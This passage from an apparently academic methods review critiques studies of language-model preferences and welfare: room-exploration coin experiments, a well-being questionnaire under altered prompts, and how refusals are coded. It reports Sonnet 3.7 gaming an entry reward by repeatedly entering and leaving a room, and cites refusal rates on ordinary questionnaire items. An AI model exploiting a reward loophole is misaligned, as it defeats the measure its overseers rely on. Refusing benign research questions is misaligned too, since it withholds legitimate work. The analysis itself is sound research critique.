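Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared two different instruments. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, calling each model 300 times. Then each model, acting as an agent, explored a virtual building whose four rooms contained letters to read and answer. The letters in one room covered the model's stated interests, and those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

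In the first condition, the models explored freely. In the second, they had a budget of 200 coins, and after four letters, entering the favoured room cost 20 coins, the coding or repetitive room 10, and the room with criticism 2. In the third, they instead earned 2 coins for entering the favoured room, 10 for the coding or repetitive room, and 20 for the room with criticism. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table shows the average share of letters that came from the favoured room. An even spread would give 25%.

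| Model | Free exploration | Favoured room costs most | Favoured room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Stated interests matched free choices in Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but not in Sonnet 3.7. This is good evidence that two different instruments can give consistent results.

The evidence on the strength of these preferences is weaker. Tagliabue and Dung argue that reading even 25% of letters in the favoured room suggests a strong preference when another room costs a tenth as much. But one fee gave access to all 20 letters in a room, and the coins had no other use. Opus 4 had at least 128 of its 200 coins left at the end of every session with a recorded balance. The percentages also include the four letters the models read before any prices applied, which make up about 40% of the letters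 Sonnet 4 read in sessions with rewards. With ten sessions per condition, neither of Opus 4's declines is statistically significant.

Another problem is that the models earned coins for entering a room, whether or not they read anything there. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room with criticism, collecting an average of 1,150 coins per session. This shows that it pursued coins, but not that it was willing to read criticism for them. Rewarding the models for each letter they read would have tested that directly, although Tagliabue and Dung defend rewarding entry as standard practice in animal research.

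### One questionnaire under changed prompts

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a questionnaire on psychological well-being, adapted from one for people. It has 42 statements about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, each rated from 1 to 7, so totals range from 42 to 294. The models received each statement in a separate call and completed each version of the questionnaire 20 times at temperature 0.7. The changed prompts told the model to reply in a code block, put a mathematical symbol after each sentence, put a flower emoji after each word, rate a fictional dialogue first, or dislike cats.

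| Model | Original prompt (standard deviation) | Code block | Symbols | Emoji | Dialogue | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 (5) | +26 | +16 | +21 | +21 | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 (4) | +20 | +2 | +5 | +32 | +28 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 (7) | +3 | −16 | Too few answers | +43 | +26 |
| Hermes 3.1 70B | 161 (9) | +4 | +13 | +22 | +7 | −6 |

Repeating the same prompt gave nearly the same total, but asking for a code block raised Opus 4's total by more than five standard deviations.

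Tagliabue and Dung were struck by how consistent the answers were within each condition, even though every statement went to a fresh instance of the model and half the statements were reversed. They compare the models to a radio that jumps from one clear station to another. Some of this consistency may simply come from neutral answers. A model that marks the midpoint, 4, for every statement scores exactly 168 and passes any consistency check, because reversing a 4 leaves it unchanged. Three of the four models had totals between 161 and 178 under the original prompt, so they may have been giving mostly neutral answers, and the additional tasks may have made them less neutral. The distribution of individual ratings would show whether this is right.

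### Refusals and constant answers as data

The models in such experiments are not a random selection. When Tagliabue and Dung tried out the questionnaire, most commercial models declined up to 80 to 100% of the time, so the study used only models that would answer. Sonnet 3.7 responded to the statements under every prompt except the one with flower emojis, where it mostly refused, which suggests that refusals can depend on formatting details as well as on the subject.

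In Hung's results, the share of usable answers also depended on the instrument. The exchange-rate question produced usable answers in 71.9% of calls and refusals in 8.6%, while the verbal points game produced usable answers in 92.3%. Claude refused 18.4% of all scored questions, and GPT refused none. Answers can also be missing for purely technical reasons. Hermes returned usable answers in only 37.1% of calls, largely because its output was malformed, and about a third of its responses reached the length limit. The missing answers also spoiled a comparison between Hermes and Llama 3.1, which share a base model and differ only in later training. Their profiles correlated at just 0.05, but a profile that is mostly noise would have a correlation near zero with any other profile.

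How a study codes refusals can change its conclusion. Keeling and colleagues counted them together with choices that give up points. On the verbal pleasure scale, this gave Claude 3 Opus a statistically significant result, which they describe as graded sensitivity to pleasure rewards. But the model did not choose the pleasure option in any of the 400 runs. It took the three points at low intensities and refused to play at higher ones, including in all 50 runs for "extremely intense" pleasure. Some of its refusals mentioned addictive behaviour. The regression result therefore came from the model's refusals, which the coding made look like an attraction to pleasure.

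Researchers can avoid this by reporting refusals as a separate category and calculating the result twice, first counting every refusal as a choice of one option and then as a choice of the other. If a model refuses 20% of the time and chooses the money in 60% of its other answers, its share for the money is between 48% and 68%. A conclusion that holds across this range doesn't depend on how the refusals are counted.

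Claude gave exactly zero for every exchange rate that Hung could score, and Gemini did so 96% of the time. Answers like these don't rank the outcomes. They can't be standardised if they never vary, and if they rarely vary, standardising them is misleading because a few stray answers determine the whole profile. A constant zero might mean that the model refuses to trade one outcome against another, or that it doesn't understand the question. Changing the quantities would help to distinguish these explanations from a real judgement, because a model that still answers zero when one side of the exchange grows from an hour of shutdown to a year isn't giving an exchange rate.
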